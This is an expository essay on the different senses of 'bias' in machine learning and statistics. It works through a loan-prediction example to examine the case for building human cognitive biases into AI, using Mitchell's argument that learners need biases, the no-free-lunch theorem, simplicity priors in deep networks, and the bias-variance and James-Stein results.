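# Bias in AI as a Source of Error and as an Aid to Decisions under Uncertainty

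## What "bias" means in AI, and the claim that some of it helps

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), "bias" usually means unfairness, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a face-recognition system that fails more often on people with dark skin. AI developers and researchers also use the word in several other senses. Statisticians call an estimation method biased when its estimates are too high or too low on average. Psychologists use "cognitive biases" to mean the systematic ways human judgement departs from logic or probability. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data, a bias can also be an assumption that a program needs before it can predict anything.

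Some researchers see an opportunity in this overlap. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) argues that engineers should deliberately build certain human biases into learning algorithms, because these biases can make decisions more accurate when information is poor and conditions keep changing. To judge that claim, readers need to know which kind of bias is meant at each step, and it helps to know roughly how a learning system works.

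### How a system learns from examples

A bank, for example, might want to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its training data could be records of 10,000 past loans, each listing facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debt and years in the present job, and whether the loan was repaid. The bank also needs a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers. A simple model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment. A learning algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, compares the formula's predictions with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until further adjustments bring no improvement. The bank can then enter the same kinds of facts about a new applicant and get a prediction, such as an 88 percent chance of repayment.

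A table that stored all 10,000 borrowers with their outcomes would match the old records perfectly but couldn't predict the outcome for a new applicant. The bank needs a model that makes few errors on new cases, so its engineers would train it on perhaps 8,000 of the records and count its mistakes on the other 2,000. The model generalises if it does about as well on both sets, and has overfitted if it does much worse on the 2,000 it wasn't trained on. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in the sample, for example that the three borrowers with an income of exactly 41,300 all defaulted. Regularisation is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

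Some error, called noise, will remain whatever the engineers do. Two people with identical records can fare differently because one of them falls ill, and no formula that uses only the records can tell them apart. The test on set-aside records also has a weakness, because those records come from the same years as the training data. If a recession begins, next year's applicants will differ from both, and the test score becomes a poor guide to the formula's accuracy. Machine learning researchers call such a change distribution shift.

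### Four senses of bias in one loan model

Suppose the engineers allow only formulas that add up weighted facts. The algorithm then can't learn that debt is dangerous for people with irregular incomes and harmless for everyone else, even if the records clearly show it. That restriction is an inductive bias, which is anything other than fit to the training data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. A preference for simple formulas and prior knowledge about lending are also inductive biases. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no such preference could not classify new cases.

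Statistical bias is harder to picture because it belongs to a training method, not to any single trained model. If the bank could rerun history a thousand times, it could collect a different set of 10,000 loans each time, train a model on each set, and have every model predict whether the same applicant will repay. If the applicant's true chance of repaying is 90 percent and the predictions average 84 percent, the method has a statistical bias of minus six percentage points for that applicant. Variance is a separate quantity that measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. A real bank has only one history, so it cannot observe either number directly.

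A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a norm of logic, probability or rational choice. One example is availability, in which an event seems more probable than it is because examples come easily to mind. A loan officer who reads about a spectacular restaurant bankruptcy might overrate the risk of lending to restaurants for months afterwards. A loan model can pick up this bias by accident if the bank trains it on the officer's past verdicts instead of on actual repayments. An engineer could also write a similar bias into the algorithm deliberately, and Fabi and Hagendorff have this deliberate copying in mind.

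Unfair bias, finally, is a morally or legally objectionable difference in how a system treats or serves people or groups. If the model rejects members of one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another, it is biased in this sense, whatever the cause.

Each of these biases can occur without the others, except that a model that has learned to predict always has some inductive bias. Inductive bias can occur alone. If repayment really does follow an additive formula, the engineers' restriction need not make predictions wrong on average, and it copies no human error and wrongs nobody. Statistical bias arises when a bank estimates the worst loss it could ever suffer on one loan by looking up the worst loss in its records. The true maximum cannot be lower than the recorded worst and is usually higher, so the estimate is too low on average, although the bank has only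 followed its data as closely as possible. Hand-written rules can have the remaining two biases. A rule that sets the credit limit partly by the first figure the applicant happened to name reproduces anchoring, the human habit of leaning too heavily on whatever comes first, without learning anything from a sample. A rule that refuses everyone from a particular district is unfair even if the bank knows exactly how likely each of them is to repay.

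Bias in one sense often leads to bias in another. Stinson (2025), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, argues that statistical bias can result in morally significant bias, and the loan model shows one way this might happen. If the method underestimates how likely people with short credit histories are to repay, and recent immigrants tend to have short credit histories, then the estimation error puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage.

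Fabi and Hagendorff distinguish only three senses of "bias": unfair machine behaviour, inductive bias and human cognitive bias. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that such a list leaves out plain error. The omission is a problem because the case for helpful bias depends on statistical bias. Fabi and Hagendorff use this sense later, calling it only "bias", when they explain why simple methods can beat complex ones.

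### Deviation, symmetry and the grounds for complaint

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard, which is the most permissive account of what all four senses share. The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They imagine a self-driving car that learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. Its behaviour may fit Pittsburgh's traffic very well but fit traffic in the United States as a whole poorly. In their employment example, women made up 7.8 percent of American aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the population. Whether either deviation is also a moral one depends on the moral standard and on how the imbalance arose.

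Sometimes no choice is unbiased by every standard. Suppose the law forbids the bank to use a fact about applicants that helps predict repayment. The bank's model must then deviate either from the law, by using the fact, or from the best statistical estimate, by ignoring it. For this reason, Danks and London regard calling an algorithm biased as uninformative without naming the standard.

That is sound practical advice, but their definition is too broad. It fits a coin that lands heads six times in ten, which deviates from the standard of an even chance and which people do call biased. But it also covers burglary, because burglary deviates from the standard of lawful conduct, and nobody calls that a bias. Waters and Honenberger, who raised the objection about crime, add that an athlete who fails to reach the required standard at a team's tryout has not given a biased performance.

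Thomas Kelly's philosophical study *Bias* (2022) gives a narrower account, on which bias involves a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". This excludes a single burglary, which isn't systematic, but not the career burglar, who breaks the law every week. Kelly also observes that in typical cases of bias, the violated standard is a demand to treat like cases alike, in whatever respect of likeness matters in the context. A fair coin has this symmetry because swapping the labels on its two faces leaves the odds the same, whereas swapping them on a bent coin changes the odds. A burglar who breaks into whichever house is easiest violates the law without obviously treating like cases differently. A burglar who picks only the homes of one religious minority does treat like cases differently, and it would be natural to call that choice of victims biased. The symmetry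 test therefore correctly counts the bent coin as biased and the ordinary burglary as not biased.

A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists systematic departures from norms that do not look like biases. Two come from Kelly: a person who always mispronounces certain words, and one who always makes the same mistake in long division. The reviewer adds a basketball referee who penalises the attacker in a kind of collision where the rules blame the defender. The referee does this to both teams equally, and so seems merely incompetent. Kelly replies to such cases that the account is an explication, which picks out a theoretically useful notion close to the ordinary meaning of a word and accepts some mismatch with usage at the edges. The reviewer thinks the mismatch is too large for that defence. Symmetry partly explains why the referee seems unbiased, since both teams get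 the same treatment. But attackers and defenders do not, and an attacker who has just lost the ball might well call the referee biased. The judgement depends almost entirely on which likeness counts as relevant, and the definition leaves that to the context.

A different dispute, over whether "bias" has a non-pejorative sense, bears more directly on AI. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense, in which the word is a criticism, from a non-pejorative one, as in "a biased coin". Antony (2022) likewise gives a bent coin as an example of bias with nothing wrong in it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense and denies that the distinction achieves what Kelly wants it to. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects Berker's suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. If Berker were right, "inductive bias" would be an unfortunate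 label, and the slogan that some bias is good would owe part of its appeal to a pun. The bank's engineers would still have to restrict their model in some way, but their need to do so would no longer sound paradoxical.

Waters and Honenberger brought Kelly's idea into AI and made it stricter. They define all bias as the violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard, whereas Kelly says this only of typical cases. Most of the loan example fits their definition. An inductive bias favours one formula over another that matches the records equally well. A method with statistical bias does not balance its errors around the truth, and an unfair model treats similar applicants differently. Cognitive bias fits less well. Anchoring does break a symmetry, because the same facts in a different order produce a different judgement. But the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as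 more probable than A alone, looks more like the mistake in long division.

In their 2024 preprint, Waters and Honenberger dealt with such cases by counting a mismatch between an actual process and an ideal one as itself a broken symmetry. This makes the definition too broad, because a burglary is also a mismatch between what someone did and what the law requires, so crime would again count as a kind of bias. They are more careful in their October 2025 journal article, *AI biases as asymmetries*. The preprint had presented inaccuracy, unfairness and departure from a process ideal, such as the rules of probability, as the main types of bias. In the article, these are grounds for objecting to a bias, and none of them is enough to make something a bias.

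A bent coin is always biased, but whether anyone has grounds to complain depends on how it is used. Nobody does in a magic show, but a team that loses the toss with it before a match has been cheated. A single bias can also be objectionable on several grounds. Waters and Honenberger describe a food charity whose written policy is to rank applications by severity of need first, but whose staff put those from certain places at the bottom regardless of need. This breaks the charity's own procedure and is arguably unfair to the applicants, and the two complaints may call for different remedies. Even an objectionable bias may be acceptable overall, because some inaccuracy may be worth accepting for the sake of other benefits. Waters and Honenberger treat this as a judgement to make case by case.

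In the broad sense that comes out of this debate, a bias is a systematic departure from some standard of symmetry or neutrality, and is neither good nor bad in itself. A bias in this sense can therefore be harmless, but showing that a particular bias is useful requires a further argument about accuracy.

### The argument for building bias in

Fabi and Hagendorff's preprint makes two proposals. The first is to build human cognitive biases into learning algorithms so that they predict better. The second, which raises quite different questions, is to select training data by ethical criteria, for instance by training self-driving cars only on the behaviour of considerate drivers. The preprint's subtitle mentions both "cognitive and ethical machine biases", but the subtitle of the journal version, *Why we need biased AI* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2024), mentions only cognitive biases. The definition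 of bias also changed slightly. The preprint describes bias as a distortion, a tendency towards a particular value, a presetting or a deviation from a standard, and the journal version adds "a reduction of variety". The addition fits a theory in which ignoring information can be useful, but it also lengthens a list of properties that, as Waters and Honenberger object, need not occur together. For example, a very noisy sample distorts the picture without leaning towards any value.

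The proposal about cognitive biases comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many decisions rest on scarce, noisy data about conditions that keep changing.
2. In such settings, much of a model's error comes from its sensitivity to the particular sample it learned from.
3. The right restriction on the model removes more of that error than it adds.
4. Human cognitive biases are restrictions of this kind.
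5. So algorithms that work in such settings should imitate them.

In Premise 1, Fabi and Hagendorff limit their claim to forecasts and decisions where the future may differ a good deal from the past. A bank's lending decisions during a financial crisis would be an example. They do not expect any benefit from bias in closed classification tasks with abundant computing power and few surprises, and they grant that complex methods with plenty of data do very well in stable, calculable environments such as chess or Go.

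Fabi and Hagendorff take premises 2 and 3 from the statistical literature on bias and variance, where total error depends on both. In the thought experiment with a thousand reruns of history, a very flexible model may be right on average and yet give the same applicant 70 percent in one run and 99 percent in the next. A cruder model may miss by a few points every time and still be closer to the truth in most runs, because its estimates vary so little from sample to sample.

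Premise 4 draws on psychology. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judging under uncertainty rely on a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that lead to predictable errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later defended many such shortcuts, arguing that a rule that deliberately ignores some information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, provided that the rule suits the environment. They saw speed as only a by-product. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest that the shortcuts come from human limits. People have little time and limited brainpower, and they cannot copy their knowledge directly into another person's head, so they came to learn efficiently from few examples. Computers have not had these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for example, was trained on so much text that a person would have to speak for 5,000 years without a break to recite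 it.

The paper describes itself as a first and tentative step and some of its ideas as speculative. It offers no technical design, and it states that heuristics are not inherently better than current machine learning methods. It leaves the details of how to combine the two to further research. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) made a similar proposal in the same year, that AI systems should model, understand and possibly replicate human cognitive biases, but it focused mainly on human-machine collaboration.

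The first three premises don't depend on research into human judgement. They support restricting a model somehow, which engineers already do when they use regularisation. Everything distinctive in the proposal depends on premise 4, where the meaning of "bias" changes from an assumption in a learning method to a departure of human judgement from a norm. Fabi and Hagendorff say openly that they want to turn cognitive biases into inductive ones. But they group confirmation bias and anchoring with the simple decision rules that Gigerenzer studied, and evidence that one of those rules predicts well is not evidence that confirmation bias helps.

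The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4 alone, because a human bias might be a helpful restriction and still be worse than those already in use. For a bank that regularises its loan model, copying the loan officer's habits would help only if it reduced the error on new applicants further than regularisation had.

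## Why learning needs assumptions beyond the data

If a bank copied its loan officer's habits into a lending model, it would add a bias to a learner that already has one. In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell explained why every such learner must have a bias. Later theorems extended his point, but it is easy to read too much into both his argument and the theorems.

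### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell defines instances as the individual cases a learner may meet, and generalisations as rules that divide all possible instances into positive and negative ones. The learner receives some instances with their correct labels and has to find a generalisation that also labels the others correctly. Mitchell calls the set of all generalisations that agree with every labelled instance so far the "version space". It shrinks as new examples contradict some of the generalisations in it.

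Suppose the bank records only whether an applicant has a steady income, has little debt, and has held the same job for years. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 stands for someone with a steady income, little debt and a new job. There are 8 possible combinations of answers. A generalisation labels each one positive (repays) or negative (defaults), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible generalisations.

The bank then sees four labelled cases, in which applicants 111 and 110 repaid and 011 and 001 defaulted. The other four cases, 000, 010, 100 and 101, can still have either label, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 generalisations in the version space. For applicant 101, 8 of the 16 predict repayment and 8 predict default. The split is the same for every unseen case, because each remaining generalisation can be paired with another that differs from it only on that case. Even after seven labelled cases, two generalisations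 would remain, one predicting repayment for the eighth case and the other predicting default. A learner that treats all consistent generalisations alike can therefore only look up the labels of cases it has already seen.

To go beyond the training data, the learner needs some other basis for choosing between generalisations, and Mitchell calls any such basis a bias. Mitchell's examples include factual knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training data came from, the intended use of the result, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with things learned earlier.

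One possible bias is to allow only conjunctions, which are rules that require certain features to have certain values and ignore the rest. Each of the three features can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored, so there are 27 conjunctions. A conjunction that accepts both 111 and 110 must ignore the third feature and cannot require a 0 for either of the others. That leaves four candidates: require a steady income, require little debt, require both, or accept everyone. Two of these would also accept 011, who defaulted, which leaves "steady income" and "steady income and little debt". Both reject 000 and 010, so the bank can make predictions about people unlike any in its records. The two rules give different answers for 100 and 101, but one more record of either kind would settle both cases.

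These predictions depend on the restriction as much as on the records. If an applicant of type 010 repaid a loan, no conjunction would fit all five records, and the bank would discover that its assumption was false. Until then, it would refuse such applicants with complete confidence, and since refused applicants have no loan to repay, it might never get the record that would contradict its assumption.

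The restriction to conjunctions is also much more severe than it looks. Five yes/no features give 32 cases and about 4.3 billion ways to label them, but conjunctions can express only 243 of those labelings. Mitchell gave a rounded figure of about one in ten million.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a theorem showing that, for one way of averaging over problems, no bias is better than any other. In the version for two labels, there is a finite or countable set of possible cases, and a target gives each case a probability of being positive. A learning algorithm receives a sample of cases, drawn independently from any fixed distribution and labelled according to the target. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new case that was not in the sample. Wolpert averages this error rate over all samples and all possible targets.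 He weights every target equally, so each case's probability of being positive is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other cases. The average error rate is exactly one half for every algorithm.

The loan example shows why. Whichever rule the bank picks, it gets all four unseen cases right in one of the 16 remaining possibilities, makes one mistake in four of them, two mistakes in six, three mistakes in four, and gets every case wrong in one. The average is two mistakes across the four cases, the same as tossing a coin. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey, pictures the result by drawing a curve for each classifier that shows its performance on every possible distribution of data. A classifier's curve can have a high peak somewhere, but every curve has the same area under it.

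Wolpert used this result to compare cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on set-aside records, with anti-cross-validation, which would choose the model that makes the most. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well, so Wolpert held that neither has a better formal justification. He did not claim that they work equally well in practice. His later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), traces the theorem to a formula in which performance is an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target. Roughly, an algorithm does well to the extent that it favours the targets that tend to occur.

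The obvious objection to Wolpert's average is that its equal weights make one case's label uninformative about any other's. Even if every applicant in the records with a steady income had repaid, the chance that a slightly different applicant with a steady income repays would still be one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore regard using the uniform average as equivalent to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert had already argued that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, and that among all possible weightings, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. But that count again assumes equal weights, this time for the weightings themselves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert has no better justification for equal weights than the critics have for unequal ones.

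A weaker result needs no averaging. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough for Mitchell's purposes, because it means every such algorithm suits some problems at the expense of others. It does not imply that all algorithms are equally good.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard learning methods as procedures with two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The user's bias goes into the model. We can then ask how well the procedure performs with any given model, and mathematics can give an answer.

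One way to learn is to pick the candidate rule that makes the fewest errors on n training records. With N candidates, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / (2n)). If a bank with 8,000 training records considers only conjunctions of 20 yes/no features, it has about 3.5 billion candidates, and the gap is at most 3.7 percentage points. If it instead allowed every possible way of labelling the million or so combinations of feature values, the bound would be more than 600 percentage points, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 100.

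Picking the rule with the most training errors leads just as reliably towards the worst candidate. This seems to contradict Wolpert's result that the two methods do equally well when averaged over all targets. Wolpert counts only unseen cases, while the guarantee covers all cases, but this difference hardly matters when there are many possible cases. With 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million records, the two measures differ by at most about one part in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the apparent contradiction differently. If all targets have equal weight and the sample is large enough for the guarantee to be tight, the best and worst candidates in any given model both have an expected error close to one half, so the method still finds the best candidate but gains almost nothing by doing so.

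So the guarantee is useful only if the model contains a good rule. If no conjunction predicts repayment well, the guarantee still holds, but the rule the bank finds will predict poorly. The guarantee also requires old and new cases to come independently from the same distribution, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it does not extend much beyond that. A recession would violate this assumption, and Fabi and Hagendorff expect human-like biases to help when conditions change.

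The guarantee also doesn't justify the choice of model. The bank might defend its conjunctions by pointing to earlier experience with borrowers, but that defence relies on further assumptions about how past lending resembles future lending. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress leads back to the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. But they deny that machine learning needs a single general assumption about the orderliness of the world. In their view, each application has its own local assumptions, which people can examine and dispute one at a time.

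### Why real data are easier than random data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a general claim about the world in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure how orderly data are by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string has low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. At most about one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so a dataset drawn uniformly from all possible datasets is almost sure to be patternless.

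The labels in real datasets are not uniformly random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks, models made of many layers of simple adjustable units, to compress the labels of image collections and of tables of data. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels. Compression also let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the image labels were uniformly random. In another experiment, they rearranged tables on topics such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into small pictures, with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, even though they are built on assumptions about neighbouring pixels that make no sense for a table.

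This helps explain why one kind of network can succeed on problems that seem to have little in common. It's weaker as an answer to Hume, because the datasets all come from the past, and using them to draw conclusions about future data is itself induction. People also tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern, so benchmark datasets are not a random sample of the problems one might face. But even without an answer to Hume, we can see that Wolpert's uniform average describes lending poorly, because people with similar finances tend to have similar outcomes.

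### Restrictions and preferences

The bank's rule about conjunctions is a restriction, since it excludes all other hypotheses however well they fit. A learner can also have a preference, which ranks some hypotheses above others and excludes none. The bank could try conjunctions first and turn to more complicated rules only when no conjunction fits. With this preference, it would make the same predictions from the first four records as it does with the restriction. But if an applicant of type 010 then repaid, it would move on to the next simplest rule instead of having none left. Preferences also count as biases under Mitchell's definition, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them too.

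Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His main example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of order 2 can only bend once, whereas one of order 15 can twist through almost any small set of points. The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to choose a low order, which is a restriction. Wilson instead keeps the high order and adds a penalty for using the higher powers:

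total loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the weight on the j-th power of x. Because γ is greater than 1, the penalty for a weight of a given size grows with j. If the points lie on a straight line, that line gives the lowest total of error and penalty, and the polynomial will bend only where a better fit outweighs the added penalty. Wilson tested this method on three problems of varying difficulty, with training sets of different sizes. In every case, the penalised polynomial of order 15 matched or outperformed both a polynomial of order 2 and an unpenalised one of order 15.

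The earlier guarantee can also be stated using a prior, which gives each rule a weight before anyone has seen the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a chosen rule with weight P, the term ln N in the formula becomes ln(1/P), plus an allowance for the desired level of confidence. The guarantee then depends on the chosen rule's initial weight instead of the number of candidate rules, which can even be infinite. If the weights halve with every extra bit needed to write a rule down, and the bank learns a 100-bit rule from 8,000 records, then with 99 percent confidence the rule's true error is at most 7 percentage points above its error on those records. Wilson points out that the prior need not be true for this to hold, though a badly chosen prior makes the guarantee loose.

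A restriction does no harm if it happens to be correct. Wilson cites work on physical symmetries, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties. Networks with only a preference for the symmetry often did as well as networks that had it built in as a fixed constraint, and did much better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. This is good evidence for using preferences when engineers are unsure of their assumptions, but they still have to choose which preference to use. For example, a curve consisting of a single high power of x would be harder to learn under Wilson's penalty than under one that favoured high powers.

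### The preference for simplicity in deep networks

Deep neural networks, which have many layers, often have more adjustable weights than training examples. They can fit a huge number of different functions to the same data, most of which would predict badly. One explanation for why these networks often predict well anyway, which has gained support, is that they have a built-in bias toward simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues found signs of this bias in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that take a longer formula to generate. Even untrained copies of the earlier GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple sequences more often than expected by chance.

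Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the explanation more directly. They studied functions of seven yes/no inputs, a larger version of the loan example with 128 cases and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. To measure a network's preference before training, they set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. (Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, they used a compression measure in its place.)

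Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner with no preference, which picked one of these functions at random, did no better than chance, as Mitchell's argument predicts. The ordinary networks did well when the target was simple. The researchers also weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks still fitted the training cases perfectly but made many more errors on the unseen cases of simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

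Mingard and colleagues estimate that even under the weakened preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so each function's probability has to halve with each bit to keep complex functions from dominating. The preference in ordinary networks comes close to this rate, while the weakened preference falls short of it.

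Changing the starting weights might also affect how training proceeds, so the comparison alone would not prove that the preference is responsible. But Mingard and colleagues combined the preference they had measured before training with the fit to the data to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions matched closely. Accuracy also fell as they widened the starting range for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, though these problems were too large for the full calculation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put more emphasis on the training procedure, which favours particular solutions among the many that fit the data. In their view, the method and its bias cannot be cleanly separated in deep learning, so a guarantee relative to a chosen model is harder to apply.

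A preference for simplicity can also mislead a learner. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, and that a simple rule which seems to solve one probably relies on superficial features of the training data. If all the defaulters in the bank's records had come through one broker, "refuse that broker's clients" would be simpler than any rule about income and debt. That rule might do well on set-aside records from the same years, then fail once the broker closed. The paper proposes a bias against such simple solutions, which involves training a deliberately small network first and treating whatever it can solve as a possible shortcut.

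### From a necessary bias to a good one

Mitchell's argument does not help a learner choose its bias. *AI biases as asymmetries* notes that at least one generalisation in the version space gets every new case wrong. Suppose "steady income" is the true rule in the loan example. Another rule accepts 111, 110, 000 and 010 and refuses everyone else. It agrees with all four of the bank's records and is wrong about all four unseen cases. A bank with a bias towards that rule would do worse than one that tossed a coin, and arguably worse than one that admitted it did not know.

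Mitchell's argument also doesn't show that a learner with some bias would benefit from more. The bank's regularised loan model already has the bias he says learning requires, so his argument is no reason to add anchoring or confirmation bias to it.

Philosophers met a similar difficulty in debates about objectivity. Some feminist critics argued that all human knowledge is partial because everyone inquires from a particular position, and so rejected the ideal of a view from nowhere. But they also objected to male bias in science and philosophy, which raises the question of what is wrong with being partial if nobody can be impartial. Louise Antony named this problem the "bias paradox". *The bias paradox*, a later article, argues that it arises for any theory of knowledge that gives up absolute objectivity. A version of it also arises in machine learning, because every learner has a bias and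 some biases are still objectionable.

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) argues that biases are good or bad depending on where they operate. People always have too little evidence to settle what they believe, and inborn leanings fill the gap. Children, for example, learn the grammar of their language from a limited sample of speech, which the linguist Noam Chomsky explained by an innate structure that narrows down the grammars a child considers. Antony thinks that social prejudice can develop from equally ordinary biases. Psychologists have found that people readily assume that members of a category share a hidden nature, and she argues that this kind of unobjectionable bias does harm in the wrong circumstances. According to *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches*, some feminist philosophers of science similarly ask whether a bias promotes or impedes goals such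 as significant truth and empirical success.

For a learning system, this means judging a bias together with the environment where the system will work. The assumption that steady earners repay might serve a bank well for a decade and then fail when a large local employer closes. Although Antony would blame the circumstances rather than the bias, the bank can change its model but not the local economy.

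## How a biased estimate can be more accurate: bias and variance

The third premise of Fabi and Hagendorff's argument is that the right restriction on a model removes more error than it adds. This premise depends on a formula that splits a model's error into bias, variance and noise. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) worked through the algebra for neural network researchers in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, and Gigerenzer's later defence of biased minds builds on their account.

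### Where the error comes from

Take one loan applicant and let y be the outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Of all applicants with the same recorded facts, a share m repay, so m is this applicant's true chance of repaying. A model trained on one sample of past loans gives an estimate f. Another sample would have given a different f, and f̄ is the average of these estimates over all possible samples of the same size. The error then splits into three parts:

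y − f = (y − m) + (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the three parts plus some cross products, which all average out to zero. The first part averages zero because m is the mean outcome, and a new applicant's luck has no connection with the old records. The last part averages zero over the possible samples because f̄ is their mean. The middle part is a fixed number, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Only the squares remain:

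expected squared error = (f̄ − m)² + average of (f − f̄)² + average of (y − m)²

These terms are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. In the earlier loan example, the true chance was 0.90 and the predictions averaged 0.84, so the squared bias is 0.06² = 0.0036. If the predictions scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10, the variance is 0.01. The noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.1036, and noise makes up 87 percent of it. An unbiased method whose predictions scattered by 0.15 would have a higher total, 0.1125.

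### Halving an estimate

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity without bias but with a variance of 4, so its expected squared error is 4 whatever the true value. Halving every reading cuts the variance to a quarter, from 4 to 1, but introduces a bias, because the halved readings average half the true value. If the true value is 2, they average 1, so the squared bias is 1 and the expected squared error falls from 4 to 2. If the true value is 6, they average 3, so the squared bias is 9 and the expected squared error rises to 10.

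For a true value θ, the halved reading has an expected squared error of θ²/4 + 1. This is below the original reading's error of 4 only when θ is within about 3.46 of zero. Someone who expected a value near 5 could instead move each reading halfway towards 5, which would reduce the expected squared error whenever the true value lay between about 1.54 and 8.46. If the true value were 6, the error would be 1.25, compared with 10 for halving towards zero. A bias therefore helps when it moves readings towards a value close enough to the truth, and that value can be further off when the readings are noisier. With a variance of 0.04 instead of 4, halving would help only if θ were within about 0.35 of zero.

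Reducing each reading by only 1 percent is safer. It lowers the variance from 4 to 3.92 and improves accuracy for any true value within about 28 of zero, although the gain is tiny. The best multiplier is θ²/(θ² + 4), where θ is the true value. It is 0.5 when θ is 2 and 0.9 when θ is 6. Nobody can use this formula directly, because θ is the unknown being estimated. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, cite a 1951 proof that, for a single quantity with normally distributed errors, any method more accurate than the sample average at some true values is less accurate at others.

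Geman and colleagues showed the same dependence on noise in learning systems. They scattered points over a rectangle, divided it into two classes with a wavy line, and trained on 100 different sets of 100 points each. One method, nearest-neighbour prediction, averages the known answers for the k training points closest to the new one. A small k follows the data closely, while a large k blurs local detail and so adds bias. When the line alone determined each point's class, two or three neighbours gave the lowest error. When the researchers shifted each point at random before assigning its class, so that points near the line could fall on either side, the best number rose to eight or nine. Small neural networks behaved similarly. The best network had fifteen hidden units (the adjustable units between input and output) for the clean problem and only one for the noisy problem.

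This supports one step in Fabi and Hagendorff's argument, that a more biased method can work better when the data are noisier. But Geman and colleagues could find the right amount of bias only because they had generated the data and knew the correct answers.

### Shrinking many estimates at once

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that the plain average loses its special standing when someone estimates three or more quantities together and cares about the total squared error. Five years later he and Willard James gave a simple rule that always does better in expectation. Start with a guess μᵢ for each of k quantities and a measurement Xᵢ of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The estimate of the i-th quantity is then

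μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²

The rule usually moves every measurement towards its guess, and the data determine how far. If the guesses are poor, the measurements lie far from them, S is large and the rule hardly moves anything. For 18 quantities, the measurements alone have a total expected error of 18. With the James-Stein estimates, the total is 2 if every guess is exactly right, at most 10.5 if every guess is off by 1, and at most 17.9 if every guess is off by 10. Halving a single reading has no such protection against a poor guess. With many quantities, the typical distance between measurements and guesses shows roughly how good the guesses are, but a single reading is not enough to judge this.

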